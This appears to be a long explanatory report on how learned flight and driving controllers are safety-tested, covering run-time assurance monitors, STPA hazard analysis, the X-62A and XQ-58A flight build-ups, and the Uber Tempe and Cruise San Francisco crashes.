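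If a controller trains with a monitor that corrects its mistakes, it may never learn to avoid them. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested this in simulation by training 880 controllers to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the monitor enforced speed limits that became stricter near the target. Some controllers lost points whenever the monitor intervened. The researchers then tested each controller with the monitor on and off.

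The results below are for PPO, one of the two learning methods. Each percentage is an average over ten controllers that differed only in the random numbers used in training.

| Docking task | How the monitor found the safe set | Penalty for interventions | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | Simulated the backup | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D | Simulated the backup | Yes | 73% | 46% |
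| 3D | Simulated the backup | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D | Simulated the backup | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D | Used a fixed formula | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D | Used a fixed formula | Yes | 88% | 89% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers "sometimes" become dependent on the monitor. Even when only the random numbers used in training differed, some controllers became dependent and others didn't. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it.

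The success rates also don't show how often the controllers broke the speed limits. In the fifth row, removing the monitor hardly changed how often the spacecraft docked, but without it these controllers broke the limits on an average of 155 of about 230 time steps per run. Controllers trained with the penalty averaged about one. The monitor was not the main cause, because controllers trained with neither a monitor nor a penalty averaged 132, as nothing in their training discouraged breaking the limits.

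Across the study, the training method that most consistently worked well used no monitor and penalised the controller for breaking the limits. A team can train this way in simulation, where a crash does no damage, and add the monitor for live flights. This need not conflict with the Department of Defense's advice against adding safety monitors to a finished design, because engineers can design the monitor and the vehicle together and still leave the monitor out of the controller's training.

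More recent work treats reliance on the monitor as useful. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that learn how long they can safely wait between commands, and calls the monitor a "hard safety floor" that the learned controller can use. When the researchers removed both the monitor and the penalty, the average wait fell from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a quadrotor task, and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a task of balancing a pole on a cart. Because they removed both at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the monitor alone.

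Whether a controller's reliance on a monitor is acceptable depends on how often the monitor has to intervene. Suppose the monitor fails at random, on average once in 1,000 interventions. If the controller needs it on one flight in 100, an unsafe action will go uncorrected about once in 100,000 flights. If the controller has learned to rely on it ten times per flight, that rises to about once in 100 flights. Test teams can check for this reliance before the first live flight by counting interventions in simulation, then repeating the same tests with the monitor off.

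## How do test teams find hazards and build up to live flight?

An onboard monitor guards only against dangers that somebody thought of before the flight, so test teams need a methodical way to look for hazards. They also need to sequence their tests so that, while they are still discovering the vehicle's faults, as few people as possible are near it.

The usual method is test hazard analysis. For each hazard, the team lists the causes, effects and precautions on a worksheet and rates how likely and severe the outcome is. On the imagined company's worksheet for a midair collision, the causes might include a jammed control surface, a lost radio link and a navigation error. The method works well for parts that break, because engineers know how they break and often how frequently. But software can cause an accident even when every part works as its designer intended.

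Bowers and Thomas illustrate this in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* with a drone coming in to land. Its software estimates the crosswind from how far the aircraft is slipping sideways at altitude. The estimate is too high, so the software aborts the landing with little fuel left. The remote operator, who has a report of acceptable wind on the ground, expects the drone to land and so does not force it to. The drone could run out of fuel even though no part has failed.

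### Commands that are unsafe in context

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for analyzing hazards. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft, and then name the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to those losses. Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. For each command, they look for situations in which it would be unsafe to give it, omit it, mistime it, stop it too soon or hold it too long. Finally they work out why each unsafe command might occur, for example because a controller made a bad decision despite having good information, or made a reasonable one based on bad information.

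STPA starts with the losses, which an ordinary hazard worksheet reaches last. McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, argue that this order stops a team from using the analysis to justify a plan it has already made. STPA also deliberately leaves out probabilities, so team members can't dismiss a mistake as unlikely and have to consider when a sensible operator might make it. Leaving them out is an advantage with a learned controller, because nobody has a trustworthy failure rate for one. But if the range cannot contain the vehicle, the range commander still needs an estimate of the danger to people on the ground, which STPA does not provide.

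### A wingman that turns towards its leader

Suppose the imagined jet is to the right of a crewed leader and moving to join it in formation. The command to examine is a left turn, towards the leader. The company can't forbid left turns altogether, because the jet has to turn left to join the formation.

| How the left turn goes wrong | When it is unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The jet turns when it shouldn't | It is already closing too fast to stop in time | Too close to the leader |
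| The jet doesn't turn when it should | The leader turns left to stay inside the range | The jet flies on across the boundary |
| The jet turns too early | Both aircraft are due to turn left, and the jet starts first | The jet cuts across the leader's path |
| The jet holds the turn too long | It has reached its place but keeps turning | The jet crosses the leader's path |

The situation in the last row can become dangerous within seconds. Suppose both aircraft fly at 150 metres per second, 90 metres apart, and the jet has turned 10 degrees inwards. The jet is moving sideways at 150 × sin 10°, or about 26 metres per second, so it would reach the leader's path in about 3.5 seconds. If it holds a 45-degree bank for two more seconds, it turns another 7.5 degrees. By then it has covered 71 of the 90 metres and is moving sideways at 45 metres per second, so it would reach the leader's path in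 about 0.4 seconds.

Analysts next look for causes. The jet may be using an old position report, and a delay of half a second makes the leader's reported position wrong by 75 metres. A bright cloud may spoil the camera's view of the leader's wings. Or the network may receive good data and still command the turn, in which case analysts may be unable to trace the cause any further.

The table is still useful because the company can take precautions without knowing the cause. For example, the company could fly the first runs with the jet 300 metres below the leader, have the leader announce each turn by radio, and set the monitor to limit sideways speed.

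### What three analyses found

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analysed a very similar test in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*. In their hypothetical project, Have Leash, a network trained by reinforcement learning would bring a wingman into formation with a crewed leader. A safety filter would stop the wingman from getting too close to the leader or leaving a geofence. The wingman would be either a Learjet or the X-62A, the modified F-16 on which the Test Pilot School later flew the Guardrails filter. Each has a safety pilot and a built-in system that switches off the experiment if the aircraft exceeds limits such as those on speed, bank or load.

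These layers can interfere with each other. If the filter turned too hard to avoid the leader, the built-in system would switch off both the network and the filter, and the safety pilot would have to take over mid-manoeuvre. The filter therefore has to work within the aircraft's tighter limits. The analysis also showed that if the engineer switched on the network too close to the leader or the geofence, the filter might have no safe command left, so the team added a check before activation.

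Some of the rules were only desirable, and the filter would not enforce them. Within 500 feet, the wingman should stay at or below the leader's height so that the safety pilot can see the leader. Between 100 and 300 feet, it should approach the leader at less than 10 feet (about 3 metres) per second. The team planned to teach the network these rules in training. Hobbs and colleagues required the safety pilot to know that nothing else enforces them.

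They also counted lost data as a loss, because a flight that records nothing has to be repeated, which exposes the pilots to the same risk again. The analysis produced requirements for a test that existed only on paper, so it can't show whether meeting them would have been enough. An earlier Test Pilot School project, Have Raider, used STPA in 2015 for a similar formation task with conventional control software. The project's automatic collision avoidance only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was the main protection.

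The XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet, had no safety pilot on board. Reinforcement-learning agents first flew it in July 2023, controlling its roll rate, throttle and g-load. Before the flight, the testers spent 11 days over three sessions on an STPA hazard analysis. They treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and checked whether the protections around it would be enough. These included caps on each command, automatic shut-off at set speeds and heights, training the agent to stay within limits, and a remote pilot who could disable it.

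Bowers and Thomas report weaknesses in the caps on the agent's commands. The caps applied to each command separately, so they would allow an unsafe combination. Many aircraft can withstand a hard pull or a fast roll, but not both at once. The caps also didn't depend on earlier commands, so an agent could have rocked the aircraft left and right in growing swings without exceeding any cap.

The testers couldn't easily change the automatic shut-off's height and speed limits, so they had to fly at the real limit to test it. Ideally, they would have raised the minimum height, flown down to it with plenty of air below, and seen whether the agent switched off.

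The other weakness was the remote pilot's display, which showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, although the agent was not always flying in that mode. A pilot who wrongly believes the agent is flying may wait for it to correct a problem when nothing is in control.

Bowers and Thomas call the protections effective but imperfect. Because the design was already fixed, the team had to cover some gaps with test procedures, the weakest kind of control in the Range Commanders Council's ranking. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing STPA while engineers can still change the design.

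McCafferty and Bumgardner set out to compare STPA with traditional test hazard analysis. Their aircraft was a remotely piloted, roughly one-eighth-scale model of an Airbus A320 with six electric motors, based at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. They mention no learned component. They identified 73 ways in which 33 commands could be unsafe. They also found almost the same display fault as on the XQ-58A. An indicator showed that the guidance computer was ready to take control, but not whether it had done so. Since the fault appeared on two such different aircraft, it probably stems more from display design than from machine learning.

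Much of the benefit came from drawing the diagram. The testers had thought a box called the "Datalink Management Unit" was a controller until the design engineers explained that it only passed data along. But the testers needed 10 to 15 hours of study before they felt comfortable with STPA, and the analysis took far longer than a traditional one. It also identified particular component failures poorly and could not show whether the testers had chosen the right batteries.

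McCafferty and Bumgardner conclude that STPA is likely to find more risks than the traditional method. They base this judgement on one project and did not have separate teams use each method and compare their lists. The XQ-58A findings are similarly limited, because an experienced tester might have noticed the problem with the command caps anyway. The evidence supports using STPA to find hazards in the connections between people, software and aircraft, and keeping the traditional method for parts that break.

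### Adding one danger at a time

Even the best analysis will miss something. In a build-up, the team makes the test more realistic in steps, so that the first surprises come when they can do the least harm.

| Step | What is real | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The controller's software | Nobody |
| Ground test | The flight computer, wiring and control surfaces as well | Ground crew |
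| Surrogate aircraft, simulated opponent | A flying aircraft with a safety pilot | The crew of one aircraft |
| Surrogate aircraft, live opponent | Both aircraft | Both crews |

A surrogate is a crewed aircraft that stands in for an uncrewed one. It lets a team fly an immature controller with somebody aboard who can take over, but it also puts that person at risk.

Small steps make faults easier to trace. Suppose the jet follows its leader smoothly in simulation and in ground tests, then weaves in flight behind the same simulated leader. The leader's data haven't changed, so the engineers can concentrate on the real air and how the aircraft responds to commands. If the team had gone straight from simulation to a live leader, the cause could also have been the camera, the radio or the other pilot.

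For Have Leash, the leader could be a computer simulation, a pilot in a simulator on the ground or a real aircraft. The first two would remove the risk of a collision and save the cost of a second aircraft. But a simulated leader has no glare or jet wash, so success behind one doesn't show that the wingman can cope with either. The team also planned to test the filter with both the neural network and a scripted controller, which could repeat the same dangerous approach each time.

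How much a team can learn before take-off depends on the simulator. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (November 2026) makes the general point that agents keep more of what they have learned when the simulator models the aircraft and its equipment accurately. But a simulator that is accurate in ordinary flight can still be inaccurate in an emergency. The Dutch team told its operators to use the simulator to practise recovering from loss of control, but to ignore how the simulated aircraft responded, because that part of the model was wrong. An agent trained in that simulator could have learned to rely on the wrong response.

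### The X-62A against a crewed F-16

The best-known build-up with learned controllers is Air Combat Evolution, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 2019. In August 2020, one of its agents won all five simulator rounds against an experienced F-16 pilot. According to The Washington Times (2024), that agent had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the simulations also lacked rules against overloading the airframe. The team added those rules before the live flights.

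In December 2022, agents from four developers flew the X-62A over Edwards Air Force Base against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot aboard. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes this first campaign. The agency had planned a stage with smaller aircraft but skipped it, which saved a year or more. Going straight to the X-62A was a large step, though the safety pilot and the aircraft's built-in limits made it easier to justify. Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he considered normal. DARPA gave no details of the differences, so outsiders can't judge how accurately the simulator predicted flight.

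Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reported that engineers made more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes over 21 test flights. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the team sometimes produced a new version within a day. Engineers loaded agents from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes loaded them after take-off.

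The X-62A first flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The agent began with defensive manoeuvres, then attacked, and finally met the F-16 nose to nose. This order made sense for safety because the pursuer has more control over the distance between the aircraft, and the human pilot was the pursuer until the agent began to attack.

Kohler says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour in the nose-to-nose engagements. If that was their combined speed, aircraft flying straight at each other would have met about 1.1 seconds later. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a higher speed, Mach 2. A safety pilot would have had almost no time to correct a wrong turn at that distance, so safety depended heavily on how the team had set up each pass.

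There is little public evidence on rule-breaking. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense, the X-62A "never violated human norms for safe flight", but neither source defines the norms or mentions how close the aircraft came to breaking them. Straight Arrow News' *AI agents go nose-to-nose with human pilots in real-world dogfight* adds that it took time to teach the agents the rules of the sky. The engineers therefore had to train for good behaviour in the air, which the agent's success in the 2020 simulator contest did not guarantee.

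### Dogfights without a takeover

During the dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the agent, according to Kohler. Hefron reported the same of the earlier flights. This is good evidence that nothing the agents did in the dogfights made the pilots think they had to step in. It also suggests that the build-up had removed the worst faults before the agents flew near a crewed opponent.

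These flights are much weaker evidence of how often the agents would fail. By the rule used earlier for crash rates, 21 flights without a takeover are consistent with a true takeover rate as high as three in 21, or one in seven. That figure assumes the flights were alike, but the engineers were rewriting the software throughout. The accounts also disagree about which flights the 21 include. Kohler's total appears to cover the whole campaign, while Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 missions before the dogfights began.

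A pilot can stop the agent with a switch, and the X-62A's built-in system can also stop it automatically. Neither account gives the number of automatic shut-offs. Whether a pilot takes over depends partly on the pilot's alertness and trust in the agent. DARPA was studying trust separately, using sensors that recorded pilots' physical responses in L-29 training jets.

The engagements were limited. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, points out that the X-62A at that time did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. Unlike an enemy, the human opponent in a test wants everyone to land safely.

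Hefron declined to say who won. In Defense One (2024), he said the purpose was to establish a way to test such agents safely in air combat. The flights strongly support that aim, because the team flew a learned controller near a crewed aircraft without an accident. They don't show that the agent would be safe without the pilots, limits and planned manoeuvres.

### From the X-62A to uncrewed wingmen

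Later flights have filled some of the gaps. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports that AI agents on the X-62A used a real infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts in eight flights in April 2026. The target was a T-38 training jet, according to Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. In a parallel programme, the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School flew another developer's agent and tested protections meant to keep autonomous systems within limits set by the operator. Bennet (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*, reports that engineers finished ground testing for both programmes within three months. These accounts call the software AI but do not specify whether its behaviour was learned.

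DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot aboard can take back control with a switch. The agency plans to move on to several aircraft at once, but its programme manager acknowledged that "many hard questions" remain about how well combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it.

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed. Anduril's YFQ-44A first flew in October 2025, and *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) described its control as semiautonomous. By September 2026, General Atomics' YFQ-42A had resumed flights after its April crash and was flying with crewed fighters (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). In early October, an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in flight (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22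 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*).

On 26 October, several of the aircraft flew in formation under Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy software. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) attributes the date to the company. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that they also carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. On 1 December, Stassis reported that the YFQ-42A had fired a missile at a digital target. This mix of live and constructive testing let the team test the release of a real weapon without putting another aircraft in front of it.

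None of these reports on the Collaborative Combat Aircraft establishes whether the autonomy was learned or rule-based. "Semiautonomous" describes how much a person controls, not how the software acquired its behaviour. Shield AI was one of the four developers whose agents flew the X-62A in 2022, but the aircraft in October 2026 may have run different software. The formation flight is evidence that several uncrewed jets can fly together under software control, but the clearest flight evidence for learned control still comes from the X-62A and the XQ-58A in 2022 and 2023.

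## What protects bystanders when the trial is on a public road?

The strongest protection on a test range is keeping bystanders out. On a public road, a developer can restrict the test car to mapped streets but can't keep other people off them. Bystanders' safety therefore depends on how rarely the car crashes, which is hard to estimate for a learned system.

Pedestrians have not agreed to take part either, and may not realise that the approaching car is a prototype.

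Stopping the vehicle is also less safe on a road, because other traffic keeps moving. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's self-driving test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, apart from the fatal one described below. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Nobody has shown how many of these followed sharp braking, but the risk of rear-end collisions gives developers a reason to avoid braking for hazards that aren't there.

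Most early road trials depend on a safety driver, who sits at the wheel, watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, and it had a safety driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

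| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What the car and driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car was travelling at 44 mph, and the driver had just looked down |
| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object | No response |
| 4.2 | A stationary vehicle | No response |
| 3.9 | A vehicle moving along the next lane | The car came out of a bend |
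| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 | A stationary bicycle, then one moving along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | The software recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| About 1 | | The driver looked up |
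| 0.2 | Still a bicycle in the car's path | An alarm sounded, and the software planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The driver turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving across the road. It treated her as stationary or predicted that she would follow the lane like a vehicle. Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although it trained its safety drivers to expect this. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

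The software treated a situation as an emergency if it needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very sudden increase in braking. It then waited one second, without warning the driver, to check whether the hazard was real. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms. After the delay, the software braked hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

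When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment, without the delay, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to below 18 mph. However, Uber also limited the increase in braking to 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and the car had only 1.2 seconds before impact.

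The Volvo came with its own emergency braking. Uber switched this off during autonomous driving because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results with a real car and a crash dummy. Uber had therefore removed the kind of simple, independent monitor that ranges value. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by changing the frequency of its radars and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

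### Why a safety driver may fail to notice

The Tempe driver was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed, through weak risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and a lack of effective measures against automation complacency, which is the tendency to stop watching a machine closely because it usually works.

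Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. The remaining driver had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. When they did, usually after a complaint, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Nobody had checked the recordings of this driver, who had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager and no formal safety plan.

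Even conscientious people are poor at watching for occasional events over long periods. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Later research cited by the NTSB found that people are worse at detecting failures when the automation fails less often, so a safety driver may become less reliable as the software improves.

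A driver who notices a problem still needs time to act. In a 2017 simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. They typically took about 4.6 seconds if they had been watching the road and 6 seconds if they had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. People react faster in an emergency, so these figures are a poor guide to how quickly someone can brake. They are better evidence of how much drivers vary, which matters when a company relies on every one of them.

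In Tempe, an attentive driver would have had to brake hard within 3.5 seconds of the software's first detection, or within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. The NTSB concluded that this was probably enough time. The margin was narrow, though. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed a later crash, gives typical reaction times at night of 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected hazard and 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for an expected one. A safety driver actively looking for pedestrians could have stopped, but one whose attention had drifted might only have reduced the impact.

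Test pilots have an easier job in this respect. The X-62A's safety pilots flew short, rehearsed engagements and knew when the dangerous moment would come. Uber's drivers repeated the same loop for up to ten hours a day, with a compulsory break only after four and a half hours. Changing the drivers' job can reduce that difference, though selecting better drivers would not remove it. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited time at the wheel to four hours per shift and installed cameras that sounded an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds.

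### The fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a car with no safety driver, belonging to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, seriously injured a woman in San Francisco. A human driver in the next lane had hit her first, throwing her into the Cruise car's path, and fled. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Experts disagree about how much the car was to blame for initially hitting the pedestrian. Exponent, which Cruise had hired, calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but it started braking about half a second later. In the investigation report that Cruise (2024) released, Exponent argues that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, puts more responsibility on the car. It had sped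 up while she crossed its lane, and its camera recorded the earlier collision 2.9 seconds before the car hit her, but the software did not treat her crossing or that collision as a warning. Koopman's criticism is persuasive because developers often promote these cars for their wide view and fast reactions.

What followed is less disputed. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her, then moved off again one-twentieth of a second later. Its main distance sensors had detected only the woman's raised leg before the impact, so the software placed her beside the car when she was in front of it. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over after a side collision. It was already in the outside lane, but a map error led the software to treat that lane as an unacceptable place to stop.

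The car reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. It stopped only because one of its wheels slipped against her legs, which the software classified as a vehicle fault. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then.

Pulling over was a fallback manoeuvre, meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a state that requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so checking that each part worked as designed would not have revealed the danger. Like the lost-link routine that failed on the Fire Scout helicopter, a post-crash manoeuvre rarely runs, so millions of ordinary miles barely test it. A team could test it on a closed track by placing a dummy under the car,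 blocking some sensors and loading an incorrect map.

Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for a remote operator's approval before moving again. This is a sensible rule after a possible collision with a person, but it would not suit every situation. A stopped car could block an ambulance or a railway crossing, and Cruise's cars had already obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco.

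Cruise also failed to inform its regulators properly. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but the staff who briefed government officials planned to play a video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The law firm that Cruise hired found no proof of intent to mislead, but it had not interviewed the regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

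### Removing the driver in stages

Road trials also build up in stages. California requires companies to test with a safety driver before driverless testing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). Deployment requires a further permit. A company may need up to 500,000 test miles and safety cases before it can progress, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

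For the first stage, the engineering society SAE International publishes guidance, J3018, on how companies should select and train safety drivers and run tests of prototype automated vehicles on public roads. Uber's experience suggests that training alone is a weak safeguard. The Tempe driver had completed a three-week course that included practice with dummies standing in for jaywalking pedestrians, but no one checked whether the driver still followed that training months later.

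Companies also set their own criteria for removing the driver. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, has published guidelines for approving new software that cover predicted collisions, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and compliance with traffic rules. Checking behaviour as well as collisions is useful because a system with a low crash rate can still behave dangerously in specific situations. However, the company judges for itself whether it has met the criteria, and it wants to remove the driver.

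When there is no safety driver in the car, remote assistance staff do part of the job from a control centre. They help the car with problems such as getting around a blocked lane, but they do not usually drive it or watch it continuously. This works when the car can stop safely and wait, but it is far too slow for a sudden emergency. The Cruise car, for example, hit the woman, stopped, dragged her and stopped again in less than nine seconds. Remote assistance therefore cannot replace a safety driver's ability to brake, and the software has to handle such emergencies alone.

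### Who sets the rules

On 28 April 2026, California adopted new rules that for the first time allow trials of heavy driverless trucks. Some provisions applied immediately and others take effect in stages, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) describes stricter requirements for permits, safety cases and reporting. Robotaxi companies must also follow separate rules from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

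Several of the changes address problems that driverless cars have caused on the street. CDLLife (2026) reported that police can now send the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and that officials can electronically order cars to stay out of an emergency area. This last power gives a city something like a range's ability to clear an area, though it removes the test vehicles rather than the people.

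The federal government regulates the vehicle more than the trial. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible defects afterwards. A company whose design does not meet a standard can ask for an exemption. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, reported in September that the robotaxi company Zoox had applied for an exemption and won approval in July. Tesla had instead certified up to 1,000 Cybercabs itself, and NHTSA was investigating.

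Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise had to file a report within a day and further reports after 10 and 30 days. In June 2025 the agency relaxed the first deadline for serious crashes to five days. These reports help regulators find patterns across companies, but as the Cruise case shows, they depend on companies giving a complete account.

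After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary, and that it evaluate them before testing began. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for having no application process focused on safety. Shortly before the crash, Arizona's governor had ordered companies testing without a driver to declare that they met certain conditions, but the state didn't verify the declarations. Uber didn't have to make one because it had someone in the driver's seat, which the state in effect treated as enough protection.

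Britain has long allowed road trials under its ordinary traffic laws, supported by a government code of practice, with a safety driver who is ready and able to take control. The driver may be outside the vehicle. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a national approval system and requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow small commercial pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026, before the full system takes effect in the second half of 2027. Companies in Britain have one national standard to meet, whereas American rules vary by state, but "careful and competent" is much harder to measure than a limit on speed or distance.

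### School buses and closed roads

The best-documented robotaxi problem of 2025 and 2026 concerns American school buses. Drivers must stop when a bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October covering about 2,000 vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet.

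Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reports that Waymo told CBS it had repaired the affected cars by 17 November. In December, Waymo formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. In a software recall, the company usually installs an update and the car stays in service. But the violations continued, and the NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin, Texas, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026.

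In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers nearly 2,900 robotaxis, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Most of the incidents identified in NHTSA's first investigation had happened after the repair date, according to NHTSA (2026). This shows that the repair was incomplete, and that members of the public were exposed to the fault while the company and the regulator found this out. It does not prove the update made the cars worse, because the fleet may have driven more and people were watching for violations.

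Waymo issued another recall in June 2026 after its cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The recall covered nearly 4,000 vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A road worker behind a barrier is in much the same position as someone on a cleared range, because the worker's safety depends on vehicles staying out.

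### Risk without consent

Supporters of testing on public roads point first to the harm that human drivers do. The NTSB told the US Senate after the Tempe crash that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, mostly in crashes linked to human error. If automated cars could prevent a tenth of those deaths, about ten more people would die for each day that their nationwide introduction was delayed. Waymo's safety chief says that its cars already have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. Supporters also argue that nobody individually consents to sharing the road with learner drivers either, and that engineers can't discover everything a car will encounter on a city street without driving on one.

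The objection is that a company may not put some people in extra danger because others could benefit later. A learner driver needs a licence and has an instructor alongside, and most drivers were once learners themselves. The woman in Tempe had no part in Uber's trial and could not refuse the risk. Communities may not be able to refuse either. The Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. It could not order Waymo to stop, because Texas law bars local authorities from regulating automated vehicles. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, then wrote to ask Waymo whether it had stopped during those hours.

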